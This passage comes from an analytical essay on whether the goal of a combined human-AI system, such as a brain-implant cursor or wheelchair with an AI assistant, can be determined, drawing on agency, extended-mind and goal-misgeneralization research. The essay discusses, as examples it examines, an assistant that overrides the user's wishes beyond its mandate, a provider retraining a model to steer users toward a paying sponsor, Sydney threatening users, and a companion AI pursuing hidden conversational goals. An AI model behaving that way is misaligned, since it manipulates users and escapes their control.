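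This objection matters most for a composite, because the person and the assistant adjust to each other. Dividing time into short steps would remove some of these loops, since she reacts to where the cursor was a moment ago. But how well her choices serve her goal would still depend on what she expects the assistant to do. An observer could avoid this by scoring only the pair's joint behaviour, but would then learn less about each component.

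Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. Defenders of these measures can accept this. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), such a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Two observers who agree on the goal, the variables and the situations will calculate the same score. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but it is an objective fact either way.

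This reply shows that the score is objective, but an objective score for a stated goal doesn't make that goal the system's own. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if people apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. The measures still lack a definition of a goal that doesn't depend on the observer's choices, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats finding a precise one as a problem for mathematicians to solve.

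### Scoring a composite

Most of this work concerns single systems. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is an exception. It counts a group as an agent if treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts them well. One of its examples is a learning program with two parts. An *actor* chooses actions that a *critic* rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims to maximise reward, but the paper proves that the pair can behave exactly like a single agent that does. A composite system can therefore score highly for pursuing a goal that neither of its parts has.

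How well the single-agent description works depends on how the parts combine. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, and tried to predict what would happen when the citizens' preferences changed. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, treating each country as one agent reduced the error by 88.6% when the median vote won, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided.

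When there are only two targets and the person and the assistant want different ones, MEG can't show whose goal governs the cursor. Reaching one target means missing the other, so the two goals are exact opposites and their unsigned scores are always equal. If the cursor went to the person's target in 90% of conflicts, both goals would score 0.37. The signed version would give 0.37 for the person's goal and −0.37 for the assistant's.

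With eight targets, the goals are no longer exact opposites. Here are the scores for the two sets of 1,000 conflicts considered earlier:

| Goal | 450 person's, 450 assistant's, 100 other | 700 person's, 200 assistant's, 100 other |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the person's target | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Reach the assistant's target | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Reach either, valuing both equally | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reach either, valuing the assistant's two-thirds as much | 0.82 | 1.10 |

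In the second set, the person's goal scores far higher than the assistant's, as it should. But both blended goals score higher still, even the one that values the two targets equally. This is because, in MEG's model, a system's mistakes are as random as its success rate allows. If the person's goal governs, misses should therefore fall evenly on the other seven targets, but two-thirds of them fell on the assistant's.

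Someone who thinks the person is in charge could reply that these misses are still mistakes, and that they cluster on one target because the assistant keeps pushing the cursor there. That explanation fits the results as well as the best blended goal does. MEG scores the blend higher only because it cannot represent mistakes biased towards another component's goal, the kind a combined system is most likely to make.

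## Where the boundary of a human-AI system lies

An observer has to decide what belongs to a composite before scoring it for pursuing a goal. If the AI model that helps steer the cursor does so over the internet from a provider's servers, the observer could draw the boundary around the person alone, the person and her implant (the electrodes and decoder), or the person, the implant and the remote model.

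Before each of 100 attempts, the person says she wants the target on the right. The model pushes the cursor left so strongly that it usually ends up there. When she wants the target on the left, the cursor almost always reaches it.

| Inside the boundary | Inputs | Output | When she wants the right target | Apparent goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | What she sees | Her brain's movement signals | 95 of 100 point right | The target she names |
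| Person and implant | What she sees, plus electrical noise | The decoded direction | 80 of 100 point right | The same, with more mistakes |
| Person, implant and model | All of these, plus the provider's updates | The cursor's movement | 30 of 100 end on the right | The left target |

The physical events are the same in all three rows, but the model's push is interference in the first two and part of the system's own behaviour in the third.

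### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can say whether a system is an agent only after choosing a *reference frame*, a set of four commitments that match four conditions for agency.

The first condition is individuality, which requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of her or as part of her environment, depending on what she is doing with it.

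An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings. A wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Whether the cursor system is the source of the leftward push also depends on where its boundary is drawn.

The third condition is having a goal. An observer can attribute a goal to almost anything, including Dennett's lectern or a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, so the condition needs a principle for deciding which goals count.

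Finally, an agent must adapt. Suppose a program follows a fixed rule: steer whichever way the signal points. It adapts if responding to input is enough, but not if adapting requires changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also suggest that predictive power might help to select frames. If it does, some frames are better than others, though the best one may depend on the question. The frame should include the model for predicting where the cursor will go, but not for predicting which target the person will ask for.

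### How the boundary changes the best policy

Moving the boundary can change what a system ought to do without changing its behaviour. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, discusses programs that learn to play video games. Such a program often shrinks each screen image before a neural network processes it. A researcher can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives the small image, or as part of the agent, so that it receives the full one. The program runs identically and earns the same average reward either way, but the optimal policy may differ because the full image can contain details that shrinking destroys.

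Jiang gives an abstract example that also applies to the cursor. In the cursor version, there are two kinds of screen, A screens, where the left target calls a nurse, and B screens, where the right one does. A small label shows which kind it is, but the assistant's software shrinks the image until the label is illegible. Before the screen appears, the assistant can press a button that raises the chance of an A screen from 50% to 90%.

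If the shrinking happens outside the boundary, the best way to call the nurse is to press the button and then go left, which works 90% of the time. If it happens inside, the best way is to read the label and go to the correct target, which always works, so pressing the button gains nothing. Jiang used the original example to show that a program with a poor view may learn nothing useful by copying an expert with a full view, since the expert has no reason to press the button.

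Jiang was writing about learning algorithms, but the result also affects how we attribute goals. Suppose the assistant presses the button and goes left. If the shrinking is outside the boundary, an observer who assumes the system is rational can conclude that it wants to call the nurse. If the shrinking is inside, the same observer has to conclude that the system wants something else, such as reaching the left target on A screens, or admit that it makes mistakes.

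### Discovering agents by experiment

An experimenter might hope to find the agents in a system without choosing a frame. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One of its examples is a mouse that steps left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learned of this, it would start going left. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe became wider.

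The method can also distinguish ends from means. The experimenter breaks the connection between an outcome and its consequences, then checks whether the system still adapts to changes that affect the outcome. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice that sometimes makes it slip, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

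Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the causal model. If the model leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. Similarly, if a model of the cursor left out the nurse, reaching the target would look like the person's final aim. If the model left out the person's choice, the method could label the decoded direction as a decision, although the decoder only passes that choice on.

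Adding the missing variable corrects these errors, so they are not evidence of indeterminacy. If an experimenter disconnected the target from the nurse's alarm, the person would stop steering towards the target.

Kenton and colleagues accept two descriptions of one learning program as accurate, although the more detailed one contains two agents and the coarser one contains a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that Kenton's method finds an agent in the mouse example only if the causal model has extra variables for how the mouse chooses and how its surroundings work, even though the models with and without those variables are essentially the same.

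### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

Abel and colleagues took their four conditions largely from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defend almost the opposite view. On their view, a genuine agent marks itself off from its surroundings, so an observer has to discover its boundary and can get it wrong.

A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. In a living cell, by contrast, a network of chemical reactions produces the membrane that encloses it, and few of the reactions would continue without the membrane and the rest of the network. A biologist who drew the cell's boundary through the middle of this network would be wrong about which processes sustain which others.

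The same organisation gives the cell a goal of its own. A cell can survive only under certain conditions, so things can go well or badly for it regardless of what anyone thinks. These conditions set a norm for the cell, and a bacterium acts on that norm when it swims towards food. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but follow no such norm, so Barandiaran and colleagues don't count them as actions.

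They also argue that not every agent's boundary can depend on an observer. An observer is an agent too, so her boundary would need a second observer to draw it, the second observer's would need a third, and the explanation would never end.

This argument shows only that some agents must have boundaries that no observer gave them. A person who marks herself off from her surroundings could still draw a boundary around a composite. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that a composite whose boundary someone else drew isn't a genuine agent, but that follows from their definition, not from the regress. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) separates the question of how a system sets its boundary from the question of how it starts an action. An internal cause can explain how an action starts only after someone or something has distinguished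 inside from outside.

In the cursor case, the self-made boundary goes around the person, because her body maintains itself while technicians maintain the implant and the servers. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that a large language model isn't an autonomous agent, because its own activity doesn't produce it and it doesn't generate its own goals. Greater skill wouldn't answer these objections, which concern where the model and its goals come from. If the same is true of the cursor's AI model, the person has goals and the model is a part of her environment that helps or hinders her. It would then be determinate that the composite has no goals.

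Even so, Barandiaran and Almendros think that people and language models can together produce a new, "midtended" form of agency, in which the technology helps form an intention as well as carry it out. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, goes further, arguing that a person and a device can jointly meet all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions if each continuously affects the other. The person supplies the self-maintenance, the initiative and the values, but the processes that carry out the action are spread across both.

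Tomczyk also discusses a kitten whose mother pulls it close to keep it warm. Barandiaran and colleagues say the kitten isn't acting, because its mother moves it. Fred Cummins replied that if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside it. But to show that the family is an agent in the original sense, Cummins would also need to show that it maintains itself as a unit. Tomczyk's composite has a similar weakness, since the person would go on maintaining herself if someone switched the device off.

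### When an assistant becomes part of someone's mind

A different test depends on how a person uses a device. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Someone with a normal memory believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before recalling it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believes this before he looks it up, because the notebook does the same job for him as memory does for other people.

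On their account, Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets four conditions: it is a constant part of his life, he can easily get at the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it at some point in the past. An assistant that is always on, trusted and personalised could meet all four. If the person with the implant has used her assistant for years, never checks its guesses, and has approved the list of preferences it relies on, then by this test her mind includes at least part of the assistant.

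Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, apply this reasoning to AI in general, arguing that designers should treat AI as part of the user's self and aim to align the pair, not the AI alone. They suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by calculating how much information each one's decisions carry about the other's. This measure could reveal a close connection, but it wouldn't establish a boundary, because a driver who always obeys a navigation app would also score highly.

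Otto's notebook supplies a belief about the address, but the desire to see the exhibition is his own. An assistant that stores "she prefers tea" because she said so might hold one of her desires in the same way that the notebook holds Otto's belief. But she never accepted the preference for left targets that the model acquired in training, and she may not know about it. The fourth condition would therefore count her approved preferences as part of her mind but not the leftward bias, although a single neural network may produce both. This condition is open to question, because people acquire many beliefs and desires without consciously accepting them. Without it, her habit of trusting the assistant might be enough to make its bias part of her mind.

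### When a provider can change the assistant

Suppose that each of four targets brings a different drink, and a tea company pays the provider whenever the cursor reaches the tea target. One night the provider updates the model, and the next day the cursor drifts towards that target.

On Clark and Chalmers's view, the mere possibility of such an update doesn't exclude the assistant from the person's mind, since brains are also vulnerable to damage and loss. But an update can put something into the assistant that the person has never accepted. If someone secretly changed the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street, he would go there, and Clark and Chalmers's reasoning suggests that he would believe the museum was there, at least if we drop the fourth condition. It would still be odd to say that he had changed his mind.

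Kenton and colleagues' test gives a reason to extend the boundary to the provider. They note that an ordinary thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when combined with the process that created it. Likewise, a model that no longer learns won't adapt when a juice company offers the provider more than the tea company did, but the provider will retrain it, and the cursor will start drifting towards juice. Only an observer who includes the provider in the system can predict this change.

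Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions also count against treating the person, implant and model as an independent agent, because the drift towards tea follows a norm that comes from outside all three. The provider's power matters less if the provider never uses it, or if the person can inspect and refuse each update. In that case she decides what the assistant will favour, and her position is closer to Otto's when he writes in his own notebook.

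### Several goals or no determinate goal

In the drinks example, the person might want juice while the cursor system favours tea and the provider wants payment. All three claims could be true and determinate, because they are about different systems. Asking what "it" wants without specifying the system is like asking how much a suitcase weighs without saying whether it is packed. The suitcase might weigh 3 kilograms empty and 15 packed, but it has a definite weight in each case.

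A goal is indeterminate only if rival interpretations of one system remain tied after the observer has fixed its boundary. This could happen with the eight-target cursor that reached the person's target and the assistant's target 450 times each. Drawing a new boundary around the person wouldn't break that tie, because it would only change which system the observer was asking about. Frame-dependence therefore doesn't establish the second premise of the argument for indeterminate goals.

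A vague boundary can produce another kind of indeterminacy. If people talk about "the merged system" without deciding whether it includes the provider, there may be no fact about which system they mean, and so no fact about whether "the merged system wants tea" is true. They can fix this by listing the system's parts. Two engineers who disagree about whether the person is in charge should start by comparing their lists, because if only one of them has included the provider, both may be right.

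## One agent or two: rival readings of joint behaviour

Two observers may agree that a system consists of a person, her implant and an AI assistant, but disagree about how many agents it contains. It could be one agent with one goal, a person using the assistant as her delegate, or two agents whose joint behaviour does not fully achieve either agent's goals.

Suppose the person drives a wheelchair through her implant while the assistant helps control its speed, and the chair settles at 4 km/h. On the one-agent interpretation, the combined system wants to travel at 4 km/h, and its two components adjust to each other to keep that speed. On the delegate interpretation, the person wants 6 km/h and the assistant is trying to serve her, but it overestimates the danger and holds the chair at 4. On the two-agent interpretation, the person wants 6 km/h, the assistant wants 2, and the chair's speed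 ends up halfway between.

All three explain the 4 km/h. They come apart when one component stops contributing, assuming that either can control the speed alone:

| Interpretation | Both active | Assistant switched off | Person stops steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 4 km/h | 4 km/h | 4 km/h |
| Person and delegate | 4 km/h | 6 km/h | 4 km/h |
| Two agents | 4 km/h | 6 km/h | 2 km/h |

The delegate stays at 4 km/h while the person rests because it still thinks this is best for her. Evidence that the path is safe would make the delegate speed up, but would not change the speed of an assistant that likes going slowly for its own sake.

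The results could mislead an observer, because people may want different things when they act alone. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that acting through an AI can make people less honest and change how much risk they take, since the AI appears to be the one acting. If the person wants 6 km/h only when she doesn't feel responsible for the chair's speed, she may choose 4 km/h once the assistant is off. That result would wrongly favour the one-agent interpretation.

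Some real systems compensate when a part gets worse. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes BRACE, a program that learns to blend a person's control with an AI's. It takes guidance from a separate planner, which works out the best path regardless of what the person does. BRACE stayed within 8% of its best performance even with planners that performed up to 37% worse. We would expect this of a single agent with a steady goal, but also of a good delegate, which would learn to discount bad advice.

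Jørgensen and colleagues' test for a collective agent also relies on intervening on the members. They prove that, under certain conditions, members whose policies never change in response to anything can form a collective agent only in a trivial sense. If the person always pushed with the same force and the assistant always braked with the same force, the chair might hold 4 km/h without anything aiming at that speed. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that a group may fail to be one agent if rationality means that each member responds as well as possible to what the others are doing, yet qualify under another definition of rationality.

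### What the pair's choices show about each component

An observer usually sees only what the human and the AI do together, not what either would do alone. Their joint behaviour can reveal very little about whose preference prevailed.

Suppose the person and the assistant each propose one of two targets, left or right. The cursor moves only if the proposals match; otherwise, both propose again. The person proposes left 88% of the time and the assistant 27% of the time. Both propose left with probability 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24, and both propose right with probability 0.12 × 0.73 = 0.09. When the cursor moves, it goes left with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.09), or about 0.73.

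The result is easier to see in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of left divided by the probability of right. Positive log-odds favour left, negative ones favour right, and 0 is an even chance. If the person proposes left with probability *p* and the assistant with probability *q*, then

- log [*pq* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))] = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] + log [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 therefore adds the log-odds. The person's are +2 and the assistant's are −1, so the pair's are +1. Many other combinations have the same total:

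| Person | Assistant | Pair | Chance of left | Proposals that don't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | +1 | 0.73 | 68% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 0.73 | 47% |
| −1 | +2 | +1 | 0.73 | 68% |

If the person's preference is +2 and the assistant's is −1, the person gets her way against the assistant's resistance. If both are +0.5, they mildly agree. If hers is −1 and the assistant's is +2, the assistant gets its way against her resistance. The cursor goes left equally often in all three cases, so an observer can't tell them apart by where it ends up. An observer who also counted the failed proposals could identify the case of mild agreement, but still couldn't tell who had prevailed in the other two.

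A log of the separate proposals would settle this, so the calculation shows only that the sum alone does not. Even the log might not show what the assistant wants, because the same sum arises when an assistant uses Bayes's rule to combine its prior guess about the person's target with the evidence from her brain signal. In that case, −1 represents the assistant's belief that she probably wants the right-hand target, and the assistant may have no preference of its own.

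### Habits that look like goals

The pair's behaviour can also hide a division of labour in which one component supplies habits and the other supplies a goal. Suppose engineers train an assistant to copy what the person usually does, then train it further to earn a reward *r*, with a penalty for departing from her habits. The penalty's weight is β. As *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains for learning programs in general, the best policy multiplies the habitual probabilities by an exponential term for the task. For a single choice, the probability of each action is proportional to

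- habits × exp(*r* / β) = exp[(*r* + β log(habits)) / β]

The right-hand side is the formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent with no habits and the reward *r* + β log(habits). *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) uses a similar step to turn the penalty for leaving a default policy into part of the reward. That paper is about single learning programs, but the algebra is the same if the default policy is a person's habits.

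In this example, the person habitually goes left, the assistant's reward favours right, and β is 1:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Person's habits | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Assistant's reward *r* | 0 | 1 |
| Habits × exp(*r*) | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Resulting probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Single agent's reward, *r* + log(habits) | −0.13 | −1.13 |

One observer can say that the assistant wants to go right but the person's habits hold it back. Another can say that the pair is a single agent that prefers left by 1 unit and chooses a little carelessly. This is an example of the ambiguity between planners and rewards, because the habits can be attributed to either the planner or the reward.

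The two observers agree about everything the pair does at the original setting of β, but they predict different behaviour if it changes. If there are two agents and engineers lower β to 0.25, her habits restrain the assistant much less, and the cursor goes left only 12% of the time. If there is one agent with the fixed rewards in the bottom row, the same change makes it more careful, and the cursor goes left 98% of the time.

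### Averaging instead of adding

When the components' log-odds add, two components that agree are more decisive together than either is alone. Another rule, called *logarithmic pooling*, averages the log-odds. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) builds a theory of composite agents on this rule.

This approach represents an agent by the probability it gives to each outcome, and defines an outcome's value to the agent as the logarithm of that probability, so more probable outcomes are more valuable. To combine agents with probabilities *P*₁ and *P*₂, an observer chooses weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1, and makes each outcome's probability proportional to *P*₁ raised to the power *w*₁ times *P*₂ raised to the power *w*₂. If the person's log-odds of left are +2 and the assistant's are −1, equal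 weights give combined log-odds of +0.5, or a 0.62 chance of left.

Lee and colleagues ask when every member gains from joining a pool. A member gains if, by its own standards, the pool's behaviour has a higher average value than the member's behaviour would have had alone. They prove that with two outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can never both gain, because an average lies between the two starting points. If the person is at +2 and the assistant at +1, the pool is at +1.5, so the assistant gets its preferred target more often and the person gets hers less often. If they favour opposite targets, each gets its preferred target less often.

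The result depends on the weights adding up to 1. If the cursor adds log-odds instead, a person at +0.6 and an assistant at +0.4 reach +1, and both get their preferred target more often. So an engineer needs to check how a two-target cursor combines the signals before concluding that it must disappoint someone.

With three or more outcomes, both can gain even from averaging. Suppose the person and the assistant choose drinks with these probabilities:

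| | Water | Tea | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

By the person's standards, the average value rises from −0.36 to −0.32, and by symmetry the assistant gains as much. Each sometimes picks a drink that the other almost never would. Pooling makes those choices rarer, so both get water, the drink they like best, more often.

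Some sets of agents are incompatible, so at least one loses whatever the weights. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own motives loses. If the group pools its members' probabilities by plain averaging, no member can gain without another losing. Lee and colleagues compare plain averaging to picking a dictator at random for each decision. Random dictatorship was also the voting rule that made countries hardest to predict as single agents.

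These results concern whether the members benefit, not how many agents there are. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different agents that, when pooled, behave exactly as it does. They add that these agents need not match any identifiable mechanism. A person alone at the screen could therefore count as two agents, or as fifty. If "person plus assistant" is a better split of the cursor system than the countless others, that is because we already know there is a person and an assistant, not because the joint behaviour shows it.

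The theory also treats probabilities as values, which suits a language model better than a person with an implant. If noise in the electrodes makes her signal point left only 55% of the time, the theory implies that she barely cares which target she reaches, even though she may care a great deal.

Steady behaviour can hide a growing conflict. For example, training a language model to be helpful sometimes makes the opposite character easier to bring out, which is known as the Waluigi effect. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the weight on a helpful component rises while overall behaviour stays almost the same, the weight on some opposing component must rise too. Similarly, if the person starts pushing harder to the left and the cursor's behaviour doesn't change, something else in the system is probably pushing harder to the right.

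### Agents made of agents

The example of companies suggests that "one agent or two" may be a false choice. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues that organisations really are believers and agents because taking the intentional stance towards them works. A company can want to enter a new market even if most of its staff only want to keep their jobs. By the same reasoning, a person and an assistant could each have their own goals while the pair had another.

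The argument is weaker for a pair than for a company, because treating 10,000 employees as one agent makes prediction much simpler, while treating two agents as one simplifies it only a little. The one-agent interpretation of the wheelchair therefore has to be justified mainly by more accurate predictions, for example that the speed will stay at 4 km/h when either component drops out.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thinks researchers lack the mathematics for such cases. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told Daniel Filan that he counts a system as an agent if describing it from the intentional stance is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. Departments, corporations and the people in them can all pass this test, so there are agents at several levels at once.

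Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Kulveit wants an equally good theory of how an agent relates to the agents that make it up. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences combine, but the result may be a contract or a decision rather than another agent. It also can't easily express the whole group's influence on its members, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Markets and traders do influence each other, but Kulveit finds buying and selling too limited to represent everything people in a group do to one another.

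Lee and colleagues' theory meets one of his requirements, because the members and the whole are the same kind of mathematical object. But it has no obvious way to represent the whole as wanting its members to change.

Kulveit's best example of why this matters is a cult. Its members say they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match the cult's, yet they seem to have lost some of their own agency to it. A method that checks only for conflicts between the members' goals and the group's would detect no problem.

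The same could happen in the wheelchair. Suppose that after years with an assistant that prefers 2 km/h, the person comes to prefer it too. The chair will then go at 2 km/h whichever component is active, so all three interpretations make the same predictions. Since the person's and the assistant's goals no longer conflict, we can't see whose goal governs by watching what happens when they do. But it matters to her how she came to prefer this speed, and we can't learn that from her present preferences.

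Kulveit also argues that when people give an AI conflicting wishes, almost anything it does will be aligned with some of those wishes. His example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Most people saw this as a failure, but Kulveit points out that the journalist may have wanted the dramatic interview he got.

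This explanation is too easy to give after the fact. Sydney also threatened other users, and an observer would have to find a different hidden wish to explain each case. Dennett's test for a bad interpretation is that every excuse needs another, and that counts against this explanation. Kulveit's point is stronger as a warning to designers, who can't tell which wishes will prevail if they haven't said how the AI should settle conflicts between them.

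### Can one firm be both aligned and misaligned?

Some researchers argue that a system's alignment depends on which kind of agent we take it to be. They propose a "phylogeny of agents", a family tree showing how economics, biology and other fields developed their own ways of recognising agents. Their main example is a firm run entirely by AI systems. An economist may find it well aligned because it obeys the law and makes money for its shareholders. Someone who studies cooperation may find it badly misaligned because it helps drive a dangerous race with its competitors. A biologist may notice that it is efficient but too fragile to survive a shock.

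These judgements are compatible. The economist asks whether the firm serves its shareholders within the law, and the student of cooperation asks whether it serves everyone else. A firm can do the first but not the second, so "aligned" is incomplete until someone says with whom or with what.

The fields can conflict in other cases. Suppose a rival offers to buy the firm for twice its value to close it down. If the firm is an economic agent working for its shareholders, it should accept. If it is more like an organism trying to survive, it should refuse. Because these predictions are incompatible, the firm's decision would be evidence for one of them. Indeterminacy would require something more unusual, such as a long series of such offers in which the two descriptions predicted its decisions equally well and no third one did better.

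### Who holds the mandate

Another way to choose between the components is by which of them has authority. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) classifies AI agents by whether someone holds a *mandate* over them. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a person's behalf, which that person created and can revoke. Agents with a mandate are delegated, and those without one are autonomous, regardless of who owns them or where their goals came from. A self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

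Ferreira calls a delegated agent *symbiotic* if its mandate continues from task to task, it keeps track of the person's situation and state of mind, and it adapts to what matters to her within limits she has accepted. An always-on assistant that knows its user well could qualify. But Ferreira still treats the AI as an agent acting for a person, so symbiosis in this sense doesn't merge them into one agent. Applying the account to a composite therefore assumes the delegate interpretation.

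Ferreira's account also covers cases where an outside company runs the assistant and can shut it down while the user holds the mandate. On this view, the company controls whether the assistant operates, and the user decides what it is entitled to do for her.

But a mandate assigns authority and doesn't describe goals. Ferreira accepts that an agent's own intentions and values may differ from its mandate, and defines *agency loss* to measure the difference in what it does:

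- agency loss = value of the best authorised action − value of the action the agent chose

Suppose a user authorises an assistant to fetch her a drink, and her mandate gives juice a value of 10 and tea a value of 4. If the assistant fetches tea because its training favoured tea, the agency loss is 6, the difference between the two values under her mandate. This calculation makes sense only if the assistant can have a mandate to serve her wishes and still fail to pursue them.

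Ferreira makes the same point with thermostats. The temperature someone sets on a thermostat counts as a minimal mandate, although the thermostat is too simple to count as an agent. So the existence of a mandate doesn't show that a system has goals, let alone whose they are.

If the wheelchair user holds the mandate, the assistant's designers have a good reason to make it go at 6 km/h when she wants 6, but the two-agent interpretation could still be true. An assistant that prefers 2 km/h and slows the chair to 4 is exceeding its authority, and it can do so only if it has some aim or habit that her mandate doesn't explain.

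A working mandate affects behaviour, since the assistant will stop if she revokes it, but the power to stop a system is different from control over what it does in the meantime. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with Day, an AI companion with goals for the conversations that the participants didn't know about at first. They could end a chat whenever they liked, but some felt pushed when Day kept returning to a subject, and participants saw it as taking over when it said it was bored and changed the topic.

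Yun and colleagues concluded that the two sides negotiated control turn by turn. Their evidence is mostly about how control felt, so it can't show whose goals the conversations followed. When the researchers revealed Day's strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt manipulated. Participants had been free to leave throughout, but until then they hadn't known about the strategies that might have made them want to.

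## Whether experiments and internal evidence can pick out one goal

Someone who only watches a person and an assistant at work may never learn whose goal their behaviour serves. But researchers can create situations in which rival goals require different actions, and look for goals inside the person's brain and the assistant's program.

### Separating goals that usually coincide

Suppose the person with the implant usually wants tea, the tea target has always been on the left and the juice target on the right, and the assistant has learned from her past choices. The cursor goes left. The composite might be pursuing whatever she wants at that moment, her usual drink, or the left target. Two small changes distinguish these goals:

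| Situation | Whatever she wants now | Her usual drink | The left target |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea, which is on the left | left | left | left |
| She wants juice, which is on the right | right | left | left |
| She wants tea, and the drinks have swapped sides | right | right | left |

When she wants juice, her wish conflicts with what the assistant has learned to expect. Swapping the drinks' sides changes only the environment. The two changes together separate all three goals, which neither does alone.

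If the cursor drifts left in every situation, researchers can also swap the assistant for a copy that has never been trained with this user. If the drift disappears, it came from the assistant's training. If it continues, the cause is probably in the decoder or in her brain signals. This test helps locate the bias but doesn't show that it is a goal, since a badly calibrated decoder could also pull the cursor left.

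The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on levels that always had the coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" explained its behaviour in training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

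The tie between the two goals was therefore only underdetermination, and testing on one new kind of level broke it. The test worked because the researchers already had both goals in mind, and it left other goals tied. For example, "go right" and "reach the end of the level" still lead to the same moves, and separating them would take a level that ends somewhere other than the right.

Someone could also defend "get the coin" by saying that the program wants the coin but believes coins are always at the far right. To test this defense, researchers need to know whether the program registers the coin as it runs past. Later work has produced this kind of evidence for language models. For example, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of a maze from a model's internal states.

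### Brain-computer interfaces with an AI copilot

The cursor example resembles a real system that Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, described in 2025. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), users wear a cap that records the brain's electrical activity, so they don't need surgery. A decoder turns the recordings into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. An AI copilot with a camera observes these movements, infers what the user is trying to do, and helps.

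Four people tried it, three without motor impairments and one with paralysis from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used the arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant couldn't complete the block task without the copilot, but finished in about six and a half minutes with it.

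In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says that this participant's cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot. He explains that once a copilot has identified someone's goal, the remaining movements are often stereotyped and easy to assist. Identifying the goal is harder, and the copilot uses context and earlier movements as well as brain signals to do it. He cautions that the study had only one patient and no control group.

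Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. The cursor task gives this some support. A copilot that ignored the user and picked one of eight targets at random would be right only one time in eight, so reliable success suggests that the user's signals determined the destination. But the task gave the user and the copilot no reason to aim for different targets. To find out whose goal determines where the cursor goes, we need to know whether the user can pull it back after the copilot guesses wrong, and how much effort that takes. Average completion times don't show this, because they combine the attempts where the copilot guessed wrong with all the others. In a better test, participants might build an untidy arrangement of blocks after several tidy ones, while researchers count how often the arm puts the last block where the participants want it.

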